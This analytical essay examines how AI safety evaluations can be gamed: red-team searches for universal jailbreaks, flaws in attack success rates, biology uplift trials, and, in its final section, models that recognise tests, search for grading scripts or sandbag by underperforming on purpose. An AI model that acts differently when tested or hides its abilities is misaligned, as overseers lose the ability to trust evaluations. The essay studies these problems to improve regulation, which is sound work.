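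A red team can also adapt to the defences it meets. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart of the British institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. A test that only replayed known attacks would probably have stopped at the first obstacle.

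This takes time and skill, though, and many testers have little of either. Feffer and colleagues describe participants with limited time who kept returning to the topics where harmful answers were easiest to get. A developer that expects such testers can protect the obvious topics and leave the difficult ones unprotected.

The last part of the argument is that if skilled testers can choose any approach and still fail, the fix is likely to be real, because the developer has presumably closed many routes, including some it didn't know about. That is plausible when the search is long and covers everything the regulator cares about. But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures from the British institute showing that experts needed about five hours to get past safeguards for requests related to biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. A regulator who had seen only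 the biology result would have thought the safeguards were much better than they were.

A developer can also defeat a red team's search by blocking too much. OpenAI estimates that its hacking safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and admits that the new safeguards can hinder harmless users. That trade-off may be reasonable, but the red team sees only that its attacks fail, so here too the regulator needs to try some harmless requests.

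### What a developer can tune instead

A developer can limit the experts' search even if it can't predict what they will try. It can leave difficult topics out of the scope, allow three days for a task that needs three weeks, or hire testers who are easy to satisfy. It can also cap the number of requests per minute, which slows down testers who use software to send them.

Around the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' arrangements for outside testing of all kinds, including question sets. The comparison relied partly on the companies' own survey answers.

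| Company | Outside testers named | Longest access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 | 2 to 3 weeks | Company reviews reports on unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind | None | 3 to 5 weeks | Company staff write the reports |
| xAI | None | More than 5 weeks | Company reviews reports |

The comparison lists no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI lets testers publish freely if they test the released model, but it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. At Google DeepMind, employees also decide how severe each finding is. A company needs some control over publication, since a detailed report could serve as instructions for attackers. The same control allows it to publish minor findings and withhold a serious one by calling it too sensitive. The EU code asks companies to give outside testers adequate access, information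 and time, but a regulator would still have to decide what is adequate.

Finally, a developer can patch just the failures the team reported, much as it can write filter rules for the failed prompts in a public test. If its engineers block nine reported conversations, replay them and declare the problems solved, they have only passed a fixed-item test with nine questions. After a fix, the regulator should therefore ask for a new search in the same area, preferably by someone who knows what the patch does.

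### Found failures and clean results

A failure that testers have found remains informative however much the developer wanted to pass, because the testers can show the conversation and others can repeat it on the same version of the model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) describes this use of red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", valuable even if nobody quantifies the findings. People can still disagree about how much the failure matters, since an answer that breaks the rules may be incorrect, or useless to a novice.

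A clean result is much weaker evidence, as tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing up to the launch of the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had extensive inside access. On 29 July FAR.AI announced that it had found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in any subject area it tested. Both results may be correct. The British team had more access and could try anything, while FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, and OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses in between. But anyone who saw only FAR.AI's result could easily have thought the model was secure.

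A report that testers found nothing is more useful if it says how long they searched. A team that has the same chance of finding a failure in every hour of searching, and needs seven hours on average, would find nothing in 56% of four-hour exercises but only 5% of 21-hour exercises. As a rough rule, finding nothing suggests that the same team would need, on average, more than a third of the time it spent searching to find a failure.

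Finding a universal jailbreak cost FAR.AI roughly $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because it had found none after spending that much. That is slightly too confident. If each dollar buys the same small chance of success, a search with an average cost of $4,700 would also find nothing after $14,200 about one time in twenty. Even so, the gap between these two models and the others is very large. The figures apply only to FAR.AI's method, and someone with a better one might spend far less.

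### Hours of expert effort

Skilled testers usually find something eventually, so a regulator can ask how long they took. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Using a publicly known weakness, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system. The second took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new attack.

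Measuring effort can show that safeguards are improving even though every system fails. By the end of 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given the two systems the same result. Effort is also closer to what matters in practice, because a defence that takes an expert a day to break will stop most people who would have tried for ten minutes.

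The fortyfold difference comes from only two searches, however. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of forty or more about 5% of the time. The need for a new attack makes luck a less likely explanation. Still, the comparison doesn't show that safeguards in general became forty times better. The institute stresses that progress has been uneven, and that simple, widely available attacks still work on some recent systems.

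Developers could also inflate a measure of effort. If a rule required safeguards to withstand 20 hours of expert work, a company could slow down its test interface, lock testers' accounts after each failed attempt, or leave out half the documentation. Some of this would also hinder real attackers, but much of it would only waste the testers' time. The regulator should therefore count only the hours testers spend looking for ways past the safeguards, and should set the terms of access itself.

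Testers also learn from earlier exercises and get better software, so 20 hours of their work next year may cover far more than 20 hours today. A fixed limit would therefore become stricter over time, whereas a fixed question set becomes easier to pass as developers tune their models to it. Real attackers improve in the same way as testers, though developers might still object to the stricter test.

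### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Many exercises report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, explain why rates from different exercises often measure different things. A regulator might still be tempted to set a limit of, say, 5%, because the rate looks like the violation rate on a benchmark.

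One problem is that success rates depend on how many answers are counted for each request. In one published comparison, one attack technique succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. A re-examination found that the first technique had 392 answers to each request, any of which could count as a success, while the second had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore couldn't show which technique was better. A developer reporting its own results can make its model look safer by counting only one answer per request.

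The choice of requests matters just as much. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case. A model that helpfully answered the other nine would get a bad score despite doing nothing wrong.

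Somebody also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and this is often an automatic judge that makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected result is:

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The models are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but a 50% limit on the measured rate would let the first model through and block the second.

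Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining in advance what counts as a success and checking the judge separately for each model and each type of attack. This makes comparisons within one exercise much more reliable, but not comparisons between exercises whose testers chose their own attacks. Raconteur reports that the British institute's work on 22 unnamed models involved 1.8 million attempts and uncovered more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The resulting rate of about 3% depends on what people happened to try and how often they repeated themselves, unlike the finding that all 22 models were vulnerable.

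### When the result depends on the tester

It is easy to reproduce a failure once it has been found, but hard to repeat the whole search, because a second team may take a different route, find other failures, or find none. None of the exercises above had several equally skilled teams search the same version for the same number of hours, so they don't show how much results vary from team to team.

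FAR.AI's test gives some idea of how much the experts matter. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations of known techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided combinations of the same techniques produced 385. If each jailbreak is a separate combination, the success rate was 6% without the experts and 77% with them.

A regulator who relies on such a measure can't treat companies equally. Two companies with identical safeguards could get different verdicts because one had a better red team, and the one that failed would have good reason to appeal. The regulator also can't tell whether a longer search time this year means better safeguards or weaker testers. And if companies choose their own testers, they will learn which teams rarely find anything, and careful teams could lose work as a result.

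Using two independent teams would reduce the problem. Suppose one team finds nine failures and the other finds eight, and three of these are the same. The first team found three of the second team's eight, so if every failure is equally easy to find, it probably found about three eighths of all failures, which puts the total at about 24. Together the teams have found 14, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is usually too low for red-teaming, because both teams tend to find the easy failures first, but it is better than assuming a short list is complete.

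The regulator could also have each team attack a common reference system. If one team needs two hours to break the reference and eight to break the new model, and another needs four and sixteen, both have found that the new model takes four times as long. This corrects for general differences in skill, though not for a team that knows a particular kind of safeguard well. It works only once per team, because testers who have broken the reference system already know how to do it again.

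## Studies of how much AI helps people

The result of a red-teaming exercise depends heavily on the skill of a few experts. A human uplift study instead tests many people, some with the AI system and some without, and compares what they achieve. A developer can hardly train a model to reduce the measured uplift without making the model less useful for the task. But the developer can often influence the study's design, and a study that has too few participants or sets too difficult a task will usually find no uplift.

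### How the comparison works

Researchers randomly assign participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, and give both groups the same task. If participants could choose their group, the most enthusiastic might pick AI, and nobody could tell whether AI or enthusiasm had made the difference. The control group can normally use the internet, because a regulator wants to know what AI adds to the help anyone can already find.

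The result is often a ratio. If 20% succeed without AI and 30% with it, AI has multiplied the success rate by 1.5.

A model passes a study of dangerous abilities if people who use it do little better than people who don't. A developer could achieve this by removing knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, or adding a filter. All of these make the model less helpful for the task, which is what the regulator wants. But researchers can't let novices make anything dangerous, so they use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Ordinary biologists do many of those tasks every week, so the changes can also annoy paying customers.

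A developer could still train a model to be unhelpful with the specific tasks in a published study, and a model might underperform if it recognised the test. But the developer would need to run another study to find out whether the training had worked, and that can take months.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, which took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, about four fifths of them undergraduates, five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless.

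Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI. Then 76 people were randomly assigned to the internet group and 77 to the AI group. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The participants then had up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together, so the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

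Hong and colleagues announced their main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data thus fit a model that cuts novices' success rate by three quarters about as well as one that multiplies it by 2.6.

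The AI group did slightly better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

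Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. They put the chance that AI helps at all at about 86%.

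This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it is less trustworthy than the main result would have been if more people had finished, because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial and it assumes that the five tasks have something in common. The estimate still makes a very large effect unlikely for mid-2025 models and novices like these.

### What 153 people can show

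Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. Experts and experienced forecasters gave lower average forecasts of 12% and 27%, but these were still much too high.

A low success rate in the control group makes a trial much less sensitive. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the AI group's lead would have counted as significant only if a lead at least that large had less than a 5% chance of arising without any real effect. With 5 successes among the 76 people without AI, at least 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed. Twelve successes, more than twice the control group's rate, would not have counted as significant uplift.

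The number of successes in the control group also varies by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, a trial with these group sizes has about a 29% chance of detecting a model that doubles the rate and about a 73% chance of detecting one that triples it. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance, which would require AI to raise the success rate to about 21%, a little more than triple.

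Hong and colleagues calculate somewhat higher chances of detecting an effect, 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are three times as high with AI as without it, which here means that about 17% of people succeed with AI. By either calculation, the trial would probably fail to detect the effect of a model that doubled novices' success rate.

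This matters a great deal if "no significant uplift" counts as a pass. The next table shows how often a helpful model would then pass, assuming the same test and a 6.6% success rate without AI.

| People in each group | Model passes although it doubles success | Model passes although it triples success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 83% |
| 76 and 77 | 71% | 27% |
| 280 | about 20% | less than 1% |

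A company that wants to pass therefore has reason to run a small study, which would also save money. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, so at $25 an hour their pay alone would have come to more than $550,000. A company that runs a small study only because it can't afford 280 people per group gets the same advantage.

A small, noisy trial hurts a drug company, which has to show that its drug works, but noise helps an AI developer that only has to show that nobody found an effect.

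*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published studies in this field, where small studies are common. A trial by OpenAI in 2024 with 100 people found at most mild uplift, and a laboratory study by Anthropic in 2025 with eight people found no evidence of any. But a study of eight people could hardly have found a statistically significant effect. With five people per group, even four successes with AI against one without it would not be statistically significant. The early models may still have been of little use, and these results don't show that companies chose small samples in order to pass.

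### Choices other than training

Besides the number of people, a developer who runs its own study makes at least six choices that affect the result.

| Choice | How it can make uplift look smaller |
|---|---|
| Participants | They have never used AI, or already know how to do the task |
| Time allowed | Hardly anyone can finish, with or without AI |
| Incentives | Flat pay gives people little reason to persist |
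| Comparison group | People without the model can use other AI, for example in a search engine |
| Endpoint | Almost everyone reaches it, or almost nobody does |
| Model version | It has strict filters, few tools or an inconvenient interface |

A company can have good reasons for most of these choices. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Some said that practical limits can lead organisations to recruit their own employees or people with a security clearance. Such recruits may know more than a typical attacker, and AI can add less if they can already do much of the task without it.

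A real attacker's motivation is hard to reproduce in a study. An attacker may keep trying for a year, whereas a student on an hourly wage may give up after a bad week. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the trial, and most people attended nearly every session. If a company paid only a small flat fee, both groups might give up early, and a regulator who saw only the final figures couldn't tell why.

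The version of the model used in a study can matter as much as who takes part. Since red teams have usually got past a model's filters, a study with the filters off gives a better idea of the worst case. Hong and colleagues warn that even their unfiltered trial may underestimate the worst case, because better tools or more practice with AI could make the models more helpful.

The endpoint, the result that counts as success, is probably the easiest choice to exploit. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of people succeeded without AI. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high, so a rule that failed models only for at least doubling the rate could not have failed any model on that task. A model would also be certain to pass if the task were one that nobody could finish, even with AI.

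Results also depend heavily on whether a study is done in a laboratory or on a computer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also lists a 2026 study in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI on computer-based tasks. They used some of the same models as Hong and colleagues' participants, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The two results don't contradict each other, because the people and tasks were different, but a company that wanted a low figure could choose to run a laboratory study. It could defend that choice, because many of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed doubted that planning an attack on paper shows much about carrying one out.

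Finally, a study's result can depend on which participants are counted. When Hong and colleagues included everyone, the difference between the groups in growing cells just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). When they included only the 64 people in each group who had attended regularly, the difference was larger and significant (p = 0.025). They had specified beforehand that the analysis of all participants was the main one, but a company free to choose afterwards could report whichever result suited it.

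### Fixing the rules beforehand

The usual remedy for such choices is preregistration, in which researchers file their plan with a public registry before they start. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines that draws on medicine, psychology and economics, recommends registering both the study and the planned analysis. It also recommends naming one main outcome, publishing any departure from the plan, and monitoring which participants actually use AI.

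Preregistration still allows sensible changes. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. They did this before they knew who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold that gave the result they preferred, and they reported the change. A regulator should ask that researchers make any such change before they learn who used AI.

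Under the guidelines, researchers should also state in advance the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The guidelines stress that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect, and suggest equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. A regulator could base a better pass rule on this. For example, if it decided that a doubling of novices' success was unacceptable, it could pass a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below a twofold increase.

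Under that rule, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial would fail because the interval extends to 2.62, though they would pass if the regulator allowed anything short of a tripling. Small studies would nearly always fail because their intervals are wide, which would give a company a reason to recruit more people.

However, an honest company may need a large study to satisfy the rule. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and the model makes no difference, a study would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. If 30% succeed without AI, about 76 per group would be enough. A regulator should therefore insist on a pilot study to find a task of medium difficulty, although Hong and colleagues ran pilots and still misjudged the difficulty badly.

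For new claims about AI's effects, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This sensibly guards against false claims that AI helps people, but it could do harm if a regulator copied it for tests where "no significant uplift" means a pass, because a stricter threshold makes those tests easier to pass. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 18 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant at a one-sided threshold of 0.005, instead of 13.

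The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues sets out 28 criteria for what a company should publish. They formally apply only to question sets on chemistry and biology, but several would suit uplift studies just as well. A company should say which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. If the details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can read them and confirm that they exist.

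An appendix to STREAM gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies. Under this advice, reports should describe the participants' background, recruitment and AI training, the model and safeguards used, and how the researchers kept AI away from the control group. They should also make clear what a small study can't show. Because the advice is about reporting, a company could follow it by describing a poor study in full.

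A regulator can go further and have an outside team run the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to disclose who had the final say over design, analysis and publication, and any support from the company whose product they are testing. Complete independence is hard to achieve. Hong and most of his colleagues work for Active Site, which doesn't sell AI models, but they got part of their funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The forum had a seat on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. Staff at several AI companies also helped with the design and logistics.

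I think this is acceptable if the outside team owns the data and can publish without permission. Some contact is unavoidable, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model or switch off its filters.

### How the results go out of date

Even a perfect uplift study describes models that people may soon stop using. Hong and colleagues' trial ended on 22 August 2025, and their paper appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released newer models. OpenAI also released GPT-5 during the trial, and the AI group had access to it for the last two weeks. The result is therefore an average over a changing set of models, which suits a general question about AI in mid-2025 but not a decision about one product.

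A pass could also become outdated even if the developer never changes the model, because people may get better at using AI. Someone who has used AI every day for two years may get more out of the same model than the novices of 2025 did after four hours of training.

Control groups are becoming harder to keep free of AI. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the group without AI admitted to occasionally using it to help with their studies, though excluding them didn't change the conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines now include AI and that websites contain more and more AI-written text. Some researchers try to limit the control group to the online resources of 2023, but this requires a lot of blocking, and participants can still use a chatbot in the evening.

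AI's measured benefit shrinks when members of the control group secretly use it. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it, so AI triples the success rate. If three in ten members of the control group use AI and benefit as much as everyone else, the control group's success rate rises to 16%. The measured ratio is then about 1.9, and the model would pass under a rule that allows anything less than a doubling.

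Sometimes people refuse to work without AI. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had this problem with software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) randomized tasks instead of people. Developers listed the work they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although many people had expected AI to save time.

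METR began a second study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part than before because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

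Leaving tasks out of a study can change its results a lot. Suppose AI would halve the time for 30 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and save 5% of the time on the other 70. The true average saving is 18.5%, but the measured saving is 5% if the developer keeps the 30 tasks out of the study.

In the second study, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI sped developers up more than these figures suggest, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The study measured ordinary programming, and no AI developer had to pass it. Still, concluding from the new developers' 4% that AI barely helps would be the same mistake that is built into a "no significant uplift" rule.

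In February 2026 METR said it was changing its study design. It was considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose themselves, and randomly assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks, which laboratory trials already use, would stop developers from holding back the work where AI helps most. METR acknowledges that assigning each developer to only one condition would make those who dislike working without AI even less likely to sign up.

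A regulator could also give the control group last year's model, so that nobody has to work without AI. This measures what the new model adds, but it could miss a large increase over several years. If every yearly model multiplied novices' success by 1.4, each increase would look harmless, and after five years success would be more than five times as high. To detect this, the regulator would have to keep one old model as a permanent reference and would still need people willing to use it.

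### Describing behaviour instead of testing for uplift

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for a statistical verdict. They ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had up to two attempts at a three-day task.

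On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it. A chemical analysis then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without it. The AI group led by one or two people, depending on the endpoint, but with such small groups none of these differences is significant. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices can do alone.

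Romero-Severson and colleagues found it more useful to watch what people did, which led them to conclusions they would not have drawn from a success rate alone. In earlier trial runs, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They concluded that the instructions for specific machines are a weak point, and that refusing to give them might be one way to limit misuse.

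They argue that formal testing doesn't make sense because people differ too much in talent, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend "description over power", which means keeping detailed records of mistakes and progress at each stage rather than recruiting enough people for a statistically significant result. They add that regulators don't currently use these studies simply to decide whether to go ahead or stop. Running one for every new model would take too long anyway.

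If they are right, an uplift study can't have a pass mark. A regulator could still require companies to run one and publish what happened, then use the findings to decide which safeguards each company needs. Companies would have less reason to deliberately run a small study, since finding nothing would not earn them a pass. But a company could still describe its results flatteringly, so the regulator would have to fix the list of observations in advance and have an outsider make them.

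I find the argument convincing for a study of ten people but much less so for a larger one. Researchers assign people at random because people differ, and with enough participants those differences tend to even out. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a large study is possible, though theirs turned out to be too small for the task. It also shows that a study can combine description with statistics. Counting completed steps used far more of the available information than counting only the nine people who finished, and a regulator could set a limit on progress through the steps if the researchers defined them beforehand.

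Romero-Severson and colleagues propose keeping up with new models by running one or a few very large studies, finding exactly where AI helps people, and turning those moments into a benchmark that researchers can run on every new model. That would be far quicker than recruiting new volunteers each time. But the benchmark would be a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring, which a developer could train on like any other. A regulator would therefore have to keep the questions secret and check from time to time, with real people, that a low score still meant little help.

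## Models that recognise or exploit a test

All the tuning described so far requires somebody at the company to act, even if only by collecting training data carelessly. But a test can also lose its value because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, or because it gets a high score in ways the testers didn't intend. Some carmakers programmed their diesel cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

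Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. During a retrieval task in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that somebody might have inserted the text it had been asked to find as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. The remark did no harm, but a model that recognises a safety test might refuse requests it would otherwise answer, and one that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might hide them.

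### How researchers measure recognition

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. The run was part of training OpenAI's o3 model and came before any safety training, according to *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. Recognition therefore grew while OpenAI was training the model to be more capable, not to pass safety tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts during tests.

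OpenAI has since found that o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about grading and oversight during this kind of training, in both games and tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 12.6% and 51.8% for open models given harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports at least a weak sign of awareness in only 0.2% to 6.1% of answers to questions from an honesty benchmark. Some of the models in the two studies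 were closely related, so much of the difference probably comes from the questions and from how strictly the researchers counted.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to add a certain kind of annotation more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The models still added the annotation more often in tests, by 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. These models had special training, but *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised a test without showing this in its reasoning.

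Another method is to show a model a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations in *EvalDetectBench*, a project of the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They report that the models gave a randomly chosen test conversation a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%.

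Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Google's score, for example, rose from 76% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If this continues, each new generation of models will recognise an unchanged test more easily. These figures are probably upper estimates, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it without being asked.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also train a probe, a simple program that looks for a pattern distinguishing tests from ordinary use. But a probe may detect only the prompt's format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary chats. When she rewrote ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt written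 as casual conversation. A new probe trained on all four combinations of purpose and format mislabelled only 7.2% of the ordinary requests in benchmark format and identified every casual test prompt.

The methods also disagree about individual prompts. Heidari and colleagues found little correlation between what their probes detected and what the models wrote (below 0.19 in every model). A regulator therefore can't treat a low rate on one measure as proof that a model doesn't recognise tests.

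### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then acts differently. Suppose a model refuses 95% of hazardous requests when it suspects a test and 80% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 80% of test prompts and 20% of real ones, it will refuse 92% of hazardous requests in the test and 83% in use. The score is 9 points too high, which is the 60-point difference in how often it suspects a test multiplied by the 15-point difference in how often it refuses. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would pass despite refusing too few hazardous requests in use.

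The difference in behaviour seems to be modest for most open models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 13.2% of requests when the introduction mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 18.0% when it didn't. In the example above, a change of 4.8 points instead of 15 would make the score only about 3 points too high.

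Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance even more, to 12.2%. Any hint that the answer matters may make some models more careful, whether or not they think they are being tested. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant effect, but one model's compliance fell by 44.3 percentage points under one of the two introductions. A regulator who has to judge a particular model therefore can't rely much on the average.

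Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test.

Feng and colleagues offer another explanation. They identified the 5,000 neurons inside a model whose activity changed most when it mentioned a test, and held that activity at its usual level. Mentions fell to 1.4% or less, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, also refused fewer harmful requests. However, the loss of written mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the same neurons promoting refusal directly. Suppressing "awareness" may therefore also weaken a model's safeguards, and the earlier experiment can't separate the two effects. They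 measured this split in one model, so it may not hold for Claude.

A model's behaviour also depends on what it believes a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it thought a user was testing its ability to follow instructions rather than its limits. Recognising a test can therefore make a model's refusal score too low as well as too high.

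Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could pass a test of dangerous abilities by deliberately scoring low, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike under-elicitation, sandbagging doesn't depend on weak testing.

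Leading models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on some tests and not others. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models did this when instructed to, scoring lower on tests of dangerous abilities but as well as before on general ones. Some models have also underperformed without instructions. A dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained models to do so, mixed them with decoys, and challenged another team to identify them. According to the paper, current models are unlikely to escape even basic monitoring when they sandbag on their own.

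*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right, and would get 12 or fewer right well under 1% of the time. A model that scores this low is probably identifying the correct answers and avoiding them.

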